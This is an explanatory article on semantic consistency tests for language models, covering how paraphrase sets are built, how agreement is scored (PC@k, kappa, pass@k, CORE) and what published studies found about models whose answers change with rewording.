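# Semantic consistency tests for language models, and whether they reveal what accuracy scores hide

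## What do accuracy and semantic consistency each measure?

Accuracy, the usual measure of language models, is the share of test questions a model answers correctly. Researchers measure it with a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with an answer key, and nearly always ask each question once, in one wording. Semantic consistency is the degree to which a model's answers keep the same meaning across inputs that mean the same, whether or not the answers are right. To measure it, researchers reword, repeat or translate a question and compare the model's answers with each other instead of with the key.

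In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested BERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, on the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw. For "Adriaan Pauw was born in", the model correctly gave Amsterdam. For "Adriaan Pauw is native to", it gave Madagascar, and when the missing word came before "-born person", it gave Luxembourg. The model would be marked right on this fact in a benchmark that used only the "born in" wording, but wrong in one that used either of the others instead.

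Two models can have the same accuracy but very different semantic consistency. Suppose each takes ten questions in five wordings and gets 80% of its answers right. One model gets eight questions right in all five wordings and two wrong in all five. The other gets every question right in four wordings and wrong in the fifth. Flouro and Chadwick (2026) draw a similar contrast between two models with 80% accuracy in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, and point out that an ordinary benchmark cannot distinguish them.

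Real pairs are less tidy, but they exist. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen-3 scored 81.1% and the 1.7-billion-parameter version 80.7%. Rewording produced conflicting results on 9.1% of problems for the larger version and on 21.5% for the smaller. (The sample held 152 problems, so the difference comes to fewer than twenty of them.)

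The contrast is much starker on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. LLaMA-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 1.7B scored 0.9% and 1.1%, but had conflicting results on 4.2% and 47.2% of questions. LLaMA's lower rate of conflict is mostly due to its not answering. The graders used three labels, "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and when Faghih and colleagues ran LLaMA-3.1 8B on a subset of SimpleQA, it left about 95% of the questions unattempted.

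### What goes into a consistency test

Two questions are semantically equivalent if they ask for the same information, so that a correct answer to one is a correct answer to the other. A paraphrase set is a question together with rewordings that have been checked for equivalence. Faghih and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings and threw out any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept a remaining rewording only if GPT-4.1-mini confirmed that it asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a smaller model, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, found that each version implied the other. Human annotators looked at about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed with the automated checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

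Elazar and colleagues used a looser standard, the "quasi-paraphrase", which only has to be close enough for the purpose. In the Pauw example, "native to" suggests a country as the answer, while "born in" suggests a city. By their definition, a city and the country it lies in do not contradict each other, but Madagascar is wrong however the phrases are read.

The tester also has to decide how to choose words from the model's predictions. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output every time. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Greedy decoding suits paraphrase tests because it removes this randomness, so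 a change in the answer can be attributed to the change in wording.

Other testers keep the prompt the same and sample many answers to it. In *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey of the field, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) call this output-based sampling, and they call varying the prompt input-based sampling. They warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency, because it leads a model to produce tokens it would rarely produce otherwise.

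Researchers then have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. String matching is enough for single words, but with longer answers, an exact match would treat "Amsterdam" and "He came from Amsterdam" as different, and a looser match could accept "not Amsterdam" because it shares most of its letters with the right answer. For free text, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or whether two texts mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues also used one to check their paraphrases, so a judge's mistakes can affect both the paraphrases and the grading of answers.

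### Properties that go by similar names

A model can be perfectly consistent and wrong. In tests by Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings they print, even though the product's name contains the right answer. They also scored a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact. It is 100% consistent by construction, but right 23.1% of the time.

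Some papers define consistency partly in terms of correctness. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) defines a "factually consistent" pair as a short and a long answer that are both right or both wrong about a fact. Two different wrong answers therefore count as consistent, although they would fail a test of semantic consistency.

Faithfulness measures whether an output matches the document or process it describes, rather than the model's other answers. A summary is faithful if it does not contradict the document, and an explanation is faithful if the model's stated reasons match the process that produced its answer. A model that misreports a contract in the same way on every request is consistent but unfaithful.

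Logical consistency concerns statements that differ in meaning but constrain one another. If a model accepts one claim and accepts that it implies a second, it should accept the second too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this among the constraints that answers to separate questions should satisfy. Sometimes logic requires answers to differ. Elazar and colleagues give the prompts "Birds can" and "Birds cannot", which a model should complete with different words. Semantic consistency is the special case where the inputs mean the same thing, so the answers should too. Novikova and colleagues write it as f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y have the same meaning, where f is the model.

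The term most easily confused with semantic consistency is "self-consistency", which began as the name of a technique for raising accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning step by step, sampled 40 such solutions to the same problem, and kept the most common final answer. They expected correct lines of reasoning to converge on one answer more than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The procedure never changes the wording of the problem, and the vote discards the disagreement between answers that a consistency tester wants to count.

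Other researchers have since used "self-consistency" for other things. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it for how often a model applies a concept the same way when it writes an example and when it evaluates one. In a study that Novikova and colleagues describe, the term means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Novikova and colleagues surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some authors create a definition to fit their own study, others leave the term undefined, and some of the definitions contradict each other. The metrics vary as much, from matching tokens to comparing meanings with a second model. Readers can seldom compare consistency figures from different papers without checking what each paper measured.

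### From software testing to ParaRel

The underlying idea is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses how to test software when nobody can say what the right output is. One example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, checking that the route really is the shortest is impractical. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If a tester runs the program both ways and the distances differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester still doesn't know the correct distance. If they match, the program may still be wrong both times.

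Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought this approach to language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, with a method called CheckList. They argued that accuracy on held-out data (examples kept back from training) often overestimates a model, because those examples share the training data's biases. CheckList has three kinds of test. Minimum functionality tests are small batches of simple labelled examples. Invariance tests change an input in a way that should not affect the output. Directional tests change it in a way that should push the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline should not make the model rate the message as more positive. Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing and don't need labelled examples.

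Invariance in this sense is broader than semantic consistency. For example, one test swapped place names in tweets about airlines. The swap changes what a tweet means but should not change whether it is a complaint. Google's commercial sentiment model changed its prediction in 20.8% of these cases.

Two models, BERT and RoBERTa, had accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3% on the standard benchmark for deciding whether two questions are duplicates. But when testers paired a question with a paraphrase of itself, BERT failed to recognise the duplicate 69% of the time and RoBERTa 25% of the time, which no one could have predicted from the benchmark scores.

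The Pauw example comes from ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues built a year later to test factual knowledge directly. It covers 38 relations, such as "born in" or "capital of", with 328 sentence patterns, all vetted by experts. For each fact, the researchers filled in the subject, had the model choose the missing object from a list of candidates, and counted how often two patterns got the same object. They measured consistency only on the 31 relations with a single right answer, because on the others a model could give different answers that are all correct. Greece, for example, borders several countries. The best model, BERT-large, chose the same object for 61.1% of pattern pairs, with rates from 92% for capitals to 44% for ownership.

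Within each model, accuracy and semantic consistency correlated strongly, at between 0.67 and 0.82, so a model tended to be more consistent on the relations it got right more often.

BERT is now a small, old model. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied the method to larger models, including GPT-4. They collected 191 testable relations between inputs and outputs from earlier papers and ran 36 of them a total of about 560,000 times, with an average failure rate of 18%. They then checked 937 of the reported failures by hand and found that only about 60% were genuine, so a large share of the failures such a test reports can come from the test rather than the model.

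### Competence, performance and the two claims

To interpret a model's results on a consistency test, we need the distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) defines competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the use of the language in concrete situations. People who know their grammar well still make false starts and lose track of long sentences. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker with no limits of memory or attention, so linguists have to infer the knowledge from imperfect behaviour.

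Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it does not presuppose a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can perform well without competence, like a student who passes by cheating, or perform badly despite having it, like a student who knows the material but fails because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first case.

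Some model failures do have an outside cause. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the trouble models had counting the letters in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few tokens and can't see the letters directly, so the error is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Similarly, a model asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence may choose the wrong one even though it assigns the correct one a higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) therefore suggests looking for a model's competence in those probabilities and treating its replies to prompts as performance.

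A benchmark measures only performance, and only under the conditions its designers chose. A paraphrase set also measures only performance, but it samples more of it, using differences in wording that should be irrelevant. This gives better grounds for inferring competence, though it doesn't measure competence directly. When a model answers correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others, it may lack the competence and have been right by luck, or it may have the competence and have made occasional mistakes.

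Because of that ambiguity, there are two claims to test. One is that accuracy overstates a model's ability, because some of its correct answers depend on a particular wording and would be wrong under another. The other is that accuracy understates its ability, because the model could have answered some of the questions it failed if they had been worded differently. Both can be true of the same model.

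On ParaRel, BERT-large gave the right object for 48.1% of facts in the standard wording. It was right in every wording for only 29.5%, which is evidence of hidden weakness only if the wordings really are equivalent. It was right in at least one wording for 65.7%, but luck may inflate this figure, because a model choosing from a restricted list gets eight or nine tries on the average relation. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the model had probably never stored the remaining third of the facts, since so many wordings had failed to extract them. Faghih and colleagues report the same kind of figure for newer models, but they emphasise the gain over ordinary accuracy and call it latent knowledge.

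## How is semantic consistency scored?

Every consistency score assumes that the wordings in a paraphrase set ask the same thing, so scoring starts with building and checking the set.

### Building a paraphrase set

The pipeline of Faghih and colleagues, outlined earlier, is a good worked example because they give their prompts and thresholds. They instructed GPT-4.1-mini to write each paraphrase by changing either structure or tone. Structural changes included reordering the clauses, swapping in synonyms and turning an active sentence passive. For a change of tone, the model had to keep the meaning but make the wording formal, casual or inquisitive, for example.

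The 80% limit on shared words applies to the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter text. For the question "In which city was Adriaan Pauw born?", the rewording "Adriaan Pauw was born in which city?" uses the same seven words, so it scores 1.0 and is excluded. "Which city is the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw?" shares four of the original's seven words, so it scores 0.57 and is kept. A paraphrase that only changes the word order always scores 1.0 and is excluded, so the test covers changes of vocabulary better than changes of syntax.

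In the first check on meaning, GPT-4.1-mini replied YES or NO on whether the two questions were interchangeable. In the second, the smaller model, BART-large-MNLI, had to give a score of at least 0.75 that each question implied the other. Implication in one direction isn't enough, because the two questions can still accept different answers. Asking which city Adriaan Pauw was born in implies "Where was Adriaan Pauw born?", but "the Netherlands" answers only the "where" question.

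The human annotators agreed with these checks least often on GSM8K, at 92.4%, and most often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Faghih and colleagues also required a second judge model to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, agreement rose to about 97.7%, but the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini.

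The model under test answers every wording with greedy decoding, and each answer gets a label. For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues converted equivalent numbers to one form, so that 0.25 and 1/4 matched. For factual questions, four judge models each chose one of the three labels described earlier, and a label was accepted only if at least three judges chose it, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo.

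The choice of labels affects the score. Suppose the right answer is 20 and a model gives 12 for one wording and 15 for another. The answers are inconsistent if compared as numbers, but consistent if both are labelled "incorrect". Faghih and colleagues scored the mathematics sets both ways. On the factual sets, a model that gives a wrong answer to one wording and declines to answer another counts as inconsistent.

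### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure for a whole paraphrase set is the share of answers that belong to the largest matching group. Flouro and Chadwick call this Paraphrase Consistency, or PC@k, where k is the number of paraphrases:

PC@k = (number of answers in the largest matching group) / k

PC@k is the share of k wordings of a question that get the model's most common answer, and Semantic Stability is the average PC@k over all questions. Asked to name the largest planet in ten wordings, the small model Qwen3-0.6B gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and other answers, for a PC@10 of 0.2. A compressed version of the same model answered "the sun" six times out of ten and scored 0.6. PC@k uses no answer key, so the score doesn't reflect that "the sun" is wrong.

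PC@k has a minimum of 1/k, and on a yes/no question it can't fall below one half, because one of the two answers must make up at least half of the total. It also ignores how answers other than the most common one are distributed. If five answers split 3–2 or 3–1–1, PC@5 is 0.6 either way, but 4 of the 10 pairs match in the first split and only 3 in the second. The conflict rates quoted earlier from Faghih and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of questions with any disagreement. That share tends to rise with the number of wordings, since one differing answer is enough to count a question as a conflict.

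Pairs are easier to analyse than whole sets, and they let a tester bring correctness back in. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a shuffled list of facts about people standing in some order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version turned some of the facts round ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffled the list. The right answer stayed the same. They sorted each pair of answers into one of three groups:

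- R, both answers right
- D, both answers wrong
- U, exactly one answer right

The shares of pairs with two right answers (R), one right answer (U) and two wrong answers (D) add up to 1. Mean accuracy is R + U/2, because a split pair contributes one right answer out of two. For yes/no questions, agreement is exactly R + D. For open questions, it is at most R + D, because two wrong answers may differ from each other.

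If the questions are yes/no, agreement differs between the two models from earlier, which both have 80% accuracy over five wordings. Model A always misses the same two questions out of ten, so its R/D/U split is 80/20/0 and its agreement is 100%. Model B misses each question in one wording. Of the ten possible pairs of wordings, six leave out the missed wording and four include it, so its split is 60/0/40. Its mean accuracy is 60 + 40/2 = 80%, the same as Model A's, but its agreement is only 60%.

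A tester who compares only the accuracy on each wording can miss a lot of instability. In the ordering test, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the equivalent ones, but 278 of 1,800 pairs went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right, so U was 32.9%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines "prompt robustness" as accuracy on paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. By that formula GPT-5-mini would score 1. *RoParQ* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring each question separately, using the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three paraphrased versions. But this measure detects only changes between right and wrong, so a model can give three different wrong answers without penalty.

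High agreement can also include a lot of shared error. In a second task, Jiang and Zhai asked models whether a conclusion follows from a list of if-then rules. Qwen3.5-27B's answers agreed on 82.0% of pairs, with both answers right on 55.4% and both wrong on 26.6%, so nearly a third of the agreement was shared error.

Scoring also requires a rule for unreadable answers. In the ordering test, Gemma-4-31B often began writing out its reasoning and hit a 20-token limit before it gave an answer. Over nine versions of the test, its agreement averaged 91.6% on pairs where both answers were readable. If an unreadable answer counts as a disagreement, the average is 72.9%.

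### Correcting for a favourite answer

A model that says "yes" to nearly everything will agree with itself most of the time without paying attention to the question. If it says "yes" with probability q, two unrelated answers match with probability

chance agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

With q = 0.9, that comes to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. An observed agreement of 85% is then barely above chance. The usual correction, written κ (kappa), expresses the excess over chance as a share of the largest excess possible:

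κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For this model, κ = 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. A model that answers yes and no equally often has a chance agreement of 0.5, so the same 85% agreement gives it a κ of 0.70.

Jiang and Zhai applied the correction to their ordering test, where half the right answers are "yes". With 1,024 people in the list, GPT-4.1 had 67.3% agreement and a κ of 0.30, while GPT-5 had almost the same agreement, 67.0%, but a κ of only 0.16. By the κ formula, these figures imply that GPT-5 gave its more common answer about 73% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 63%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 75.3% agreement on lists of eight people, but its κ averaged 0.00 over all list lengths.

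Chance agreement also depends on the test's format. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* therefore computes a separate baseline for each format and rescales the results so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement of 60% becomes 0.2 on an evenly split yes/no test and 0.5 on a test with five equally popular options.

κ can also be too harsh. Suppose 95% of the right answers on a test are "yes". A good model then has to say "yes" nearly every time, which puts chance agreement at about 0.905, and an observed agreement of 93% yields a κ of only 0.26. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) ran into this when pairs of people checked its paraphrases and accepted most of them. It reports raw agreement together with Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that sets chance at 2q(1 − q) for two answers. In the example, AC1 would be 0.92. The easiest way round the problem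 is to balance the answer key, as Jiang and Zhai did. Where that isn't possible, κ is hard to interpret without the raw agreement next to it. If a model gives the same answer every time, chance agreement is 1 and κ has no value at all.

### Right every time, or right at least once

When each question has more than two wordings, researchers often compare strict accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, with best-case accuracy, the share it gets right in at least one. Faghih and colleagues call the difference the reliability gap. Model A scores 80% on both measures, so its gap is zero. Model B has a strict accuracy of 0% and a best-case accuracy of 100%, so its gap is 100 percentage points.

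Testers of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, use a parallel pair of measures for repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the probability that all k do. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) credits pass@k to Mark Chen and colleagues (2021) and pass^k to Yao and colleagues. If an attempt at a given task succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

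pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Testers don't know p and have to work from a limited number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes how to do this without bias. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and the tester wants pass^4. There are 210 ways to choose four runs out of ten, and 70 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 70/210, or 0.33. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.41, but this method overestimates on average. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, since only two runs failed and any four must include a success, but the true probability may be lower.

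The order of calculation also matters. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of a benchmark's tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Computing pass^4 for each task and then averaging gives (1 + 0.13)/2, or about 0.56. Computing it from the overall success rate of 80% gives 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Milletarì and Kundu recommend computing the measure for each task first.

Counting repeated runs as new tasks makes an average score look more precise than it is. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.3, because repeating the same 20 tasks gives no information about other tasks. Likewise, 100 questions in ten wordings each count as only 100 independent questions.

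*Claw-Eval* (2026) describes pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds on performance. The single-attempt success rate lies between them, but the gap widens as k increases. For a task with a single-attempt success rate of 0.5, pass@10 is 0.999 and pass^10 is 0.001, so neither figure means much unless k is reported with it. Strict and best-case accuracy depend on the number of wordings in the same way.

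Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training by reinforcement learning, on about 500 simulated business tasks. Training raised the single-attempt success rate by between 4 and 15 percentage points in all five business areas. The difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, and it had almost vanished at pass@20. Training probably mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve, which the single-attempt rate alone would not show.

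Repeating a prompt and paraphrasing it test different things, and Faghih and colleagues caution against comparing the two kinds of result directly. Under greedy decoding, a repeated prompt should produce the same output each time, so pass@k and pass^k are equal. A model's strict and best-case accuracy across different wordings can still differ widely.

### The accuracy-consistency curve

Strict accuracy gives no credit unless a model answers every version of a question correctly, while best-case accuracy gives full credit for one correct answer. In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026) also measure performance between these extremes. They made ten versions of each multiple-choice question by reordering the options, then computed the share of versions a model got right. They call this share "response consistency", but it measures accuracy on a single question, so ten identical wrong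 answers score 0. Minimum-Consistency Accuracy, or MCA(c), is the share of questions that score at least c, so MCA(1.0) equals strict accuracy. The Consistency-Accuracy Relation curve plots MCA(c) against c.

The curve can change which model looks better. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B answered 65.9% of all question versions correctly and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 56.8%. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 39.0% of the questions right in every version, compared with 33.2% for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B.

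Cavalin and colleagues also condense the curve into one number, the CORE index. They multiply the area under the curve by a measure of how closely it resembles a flat line at 1.0, the curve a perfect model would produce. They measure this resemblance with dynamic time warping, which compares two curves while allowing either to stretch along the horizontal axis.

CORE adds very little to ordinary accuracy. A question answered correctly in 7 of 10 versions counts towards the curve for every c up to 0.7, so it adds 0.7 of its share to the area. The total area under the curve is therefore the mean accuracy over all versions of all questions. The resemblance term reduces to the same quantity, because stretching a curve can't bring it closer to a flat line, so its distance from that line is its total shortfall from 1.0. This makes CORE roughly the square of mean accuracy.

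The published figures on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark, support this. The top model has a mean accuracy of 0.643, which squares to 0.413, and a CORE of 0.432. The small excess comes from approximating a stepped curve with sloping lines. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the same model has a CORE of 0.624, but its mean accuracy squares to 0.530, and the definitions don't explain the difference. Cavalin and colleagues value CORE because it spreads models out more than accuracy does and gives less credit for guessing, but squaring any accuracy score would do both.

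Models A and B both have an exact area of 0.8, so both should have a CORE of 0.64. With the sloping-line approximation and thresholds 0.2 apart, Model A gets 0.66 and Model B gets 0.72, so the less consistent model scores higher. MCA(1.0) is 80% for Model A and 0% for Model B, which clearly separates them.

### How much follows from accuracy alone

Accuracy guarantees some agreement. If a model has accuracy A on each of two wordings, it gets a share 1 − A of the questions wrong in each, so even if the errors never overlap, it answers both wordings correctly on 2A − 1 of the questions. With A = 0.95, R and agreement are both at least 90%. With A = 0.8, R can be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and agreement from 60% to 100%. Models A and B are at the two ends of these ranges. A consistency test can therefore add the most information at middling accuracy, and very little near 100% accuracy if it uses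 only two wordings. With nine wordings and 95% accuracy on each, strict accuracy could still be as low as 55%.

Accuracy also constrains consistency measures that look independent of it. Rabanser and colleagues define "outcome consistency" as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with an average success rate of 95% can't score below 0.81, however its failures are distributed across tasks. Rabanser and colleagues present the measure as independent of raw accuracy, and an agent that fails every task on every run does get a perfect score.

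Comparing the gap between pass@4 and pass^4 with the gap that random errors would produce is more useful than comparing it with the minimum. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on every question in every attempt, independently. Then pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, and pass^4, the chance that all four are right, is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. When errors are independent, a 10% error rate is enough to produce this 34-point gap. If the model were instead always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, both figures would be 0.9. A gap therefore adds information beyond the error rate only where it differs from the random-error baseline.

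The table compares Models A and B with a model whose errors are independent, all with 80% accuracy on yes/no questions in five wordings.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| R/D/U over pairs | 80/20/0 | 60/0/40 | 64/4/32 |
| Agreement | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| Average PC@5 | 100% | 80% | 81% |
| Strict accuracy | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| Best-case accuracy | 80% | 100% | 99.97% |
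| CORE | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model A's strict accuracy is far above the baseline because its errors are concentrated on two questions. Strict accuracy is usually higher than independent errors would give, because errors cluster on the harder questions. Results below the baseline, like Model B's, need some other cause, such as one wording that makes the model miss questions it otherwise gets right.

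Jiang and Zhai give an exact version of the comparison for pairs of wordings. If a model's accuracies on the two wordings are A₀ and A₁ and its errors are independent, the expected agreement is A₀A₁ + (1 − A₀)(1 − A₁). The observed agreement minus this baseline equals twice the covariance of correctness, which measures how much being right on one wording goes along with being right on the other. Model A's agreement is 32 points above the baseline, and Model B's is 8 points below it.

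This accuracy-based baseline differs from the one in κ, which is calculated from how often a model outputs "yes", whether or not that is correct. For a model that gets everything right, the accuracy-based baseline is already 100%, so the model's perfect agreement adds nothing to what accuracy shows. On a balanced yes/no test, the baseline in κ is only 50%, and the same model gets a κ of 1.

Papers that publish strict accuracies rarely include the figure that independent errors would produce, but readers can often calculate it. Faghih and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 was right on 89.7% of GSM8K wordings on average and had a strict accuracy of 70.0%. With the original and an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question, independent errors would give a strict accuracy of roughly 36%. GPT-4.1's errors were therefore concentrated in far fewer questions than chance would predict, although a drop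 from 90% to 70% may seem to show erratic behaviour.

Jiang and Zhai sampled answers instead of decoding greedily, so they sent each original prompt a second time to measure how often the answers differed with identical wording. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to the repeated prompt in 96.4% of cases and to the equivalent version in 87.9%. Across the six main models, agreement between versions was 6 to 11 points lower than agreement between repeats. Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to the repeated prompt in 64.8% of cases and to the equivalent version in 57.3%, so most of its disagreement occurred without any change of wording. Jiang and Zhai don't attribute all of the remaining difference to wording, because a model may be less certain of its answer to one version than to the other, and they repeated only the original prompt.

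## How unstable are models that score well on accuracy?

When researchers reword a benchmark's questions, a model's accuracy usually changes by only a few percentage points, but a much larger share of its individual results changes. Faghih and colleagues measured both changes for their 13 models, using 1,129 questions sampled from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. A model's average accuracy over all wordings was usually within 5 points of its accuracy on the original wording. The largest difference was 7.3 points, for Qwen-3 1.7B on MATH-500.

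For each question, they compared the label of the model's answer to the original wording ("correct", for example) with the majority label, which is the one its answers received most often across all wordings. They counted a mismatch when the two labels differed. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% by majority vote, yet 13.9% of the questions were mismatches.

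### How opposite changes cancel

GPT-4.1's results cover 1,040 SimpleQA questions, and the counts here are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages. With the original wording, it answered about 398 questions correctly. By majority vote, it lost 45 of those and gained 46 that it had originally missed, so the number of correct answers rose by one. About 54 more questions moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy. In total, about 145 questions changed label.

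This cancelling does little harm to comparisons between models. Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy on the original wording stayed close to average accuracy over all wordings, and they still consider it a sound basis for comparing models overall. The cancelling matters more to someone who asks a question once, in their own words, and has to rely on the answer.

Rewording GSM8K questions lowered average accuracy for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. One possible cause is contamination. Benchmark questions often end up in training data, and a model that has memorised a question may fail when the wording changes. Faghih and colleagues object that rewording also turns wrong answers into right ones. GPT-4.1 missed 58 of 970 GSM8K problems in the original wording. After rewording, its majority-vote answers were right on 13 of those 58 and wrong on 17 of the 912 it had originally solved.

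The majority vote also recovered most of the lost accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wordings, 89.7% on average across wordings, and 93.6% by majority vote. So most of its losses came from problems it got wrong in only a minority of wordings, rather than from problems it could solve only in their published form. Faulty paraphrases could produce the same pattern, and human annotators agreed with the automated checks least on GSM8K.

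### Where the highest rates come from

Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model tested, had the study's highest mismatch rate (23.3%) and the highest share of paraphrase sets with conflicting labels (47.6%). The mismatches were 30 of 129 MATH-500 problems, of which 18 changed from correct to incorrect and 12 from incorrect to correct. GPT-4.1's published rates on GSM8K are much lower, with 3.1% mismatches and conflicting labels on 15.1% of sets. Stronger models do reach high conflict rates on factual questions, such as 33.8% for GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

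On the factual benchmarks, however, many of the changes are between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Faghih and colleagues stress the case of Qwen-3 1.7B on 385 TruthfulQA questions, where accuracy didn't change but 23.1% of questions were mismatches. The flip rates imply that 22 answers stopped being correct, 22 became correct, and 45 moved between the other two labels. About half of the mismatches therefore didn't change whether the answer was correct.

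The proportion is higher still on SimpleQA, where most models rarely know the answer. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3 1.7B both had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, but only about 5% of questions for GPT-3.5 and 1% for Qwen-3 1.7B changed between right and not right. These figures are weak evidence that rewording makes a model lose knowledge, but they do reveal a problem that accuracy hides. One user may get an invented answer while another, asking the same question in different words, gets no answer. GPT-3.5 tended to decline more often after rewording, leaving an average of 65.1% of questions unattempted, compared with 54.4% for the original wording.

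Flip rates among initially correct answers also need careful reading, because some are based on few answers. On SimpleQA, Qwen-3 1.7B lost 8 of its 11 right answers (72.7%) by majority vote. GPT-4.1's rate of 11.3% is based on 398 right answers.

Some of the published figures also contradict each other. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues give a strict accuracy of 70.0% in one table (the figure quoted earlier) and 87.2% in another. GPT-4.1 was right in at least one wording on 96.5% of the problems, so the share with mixed results should be 26.5% or 9.3%, depending on the table, but the published conflict rate is 15.1%.

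We can use another published figure to help decide between them. If we draw two of a problem's wordings at random, the chance that GPT-4.1 gets one right and the other wrong is 0.08 on average. This chance can't exceed one half for any single problem, so if only 9.3% of problems had mixed results, the average could be at most 0.047. With 15.1%, the average could just round to 0.08 if nearly every mixed problem split evenly between right and wrong answers. With 26.5%, it could be 0.08 without such even splits. The strict accuracy of 70.0% is therefore more plausible, and GPT-4.1 probably had mixed results on about a quarter of the problems rather than a seventh.

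### Easy questions, many times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to measure how reliably models do simple things, because most benchmarks measure the hardest problems a model can solve.

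The prompts form 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as a seed question plus three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. Some questions in a family have different right answers, so a family is not a set of paraphrases. If a model answers one question correctly and fails another, one picture may be harder for it to read, which is a different fault from sensitivity to wording.

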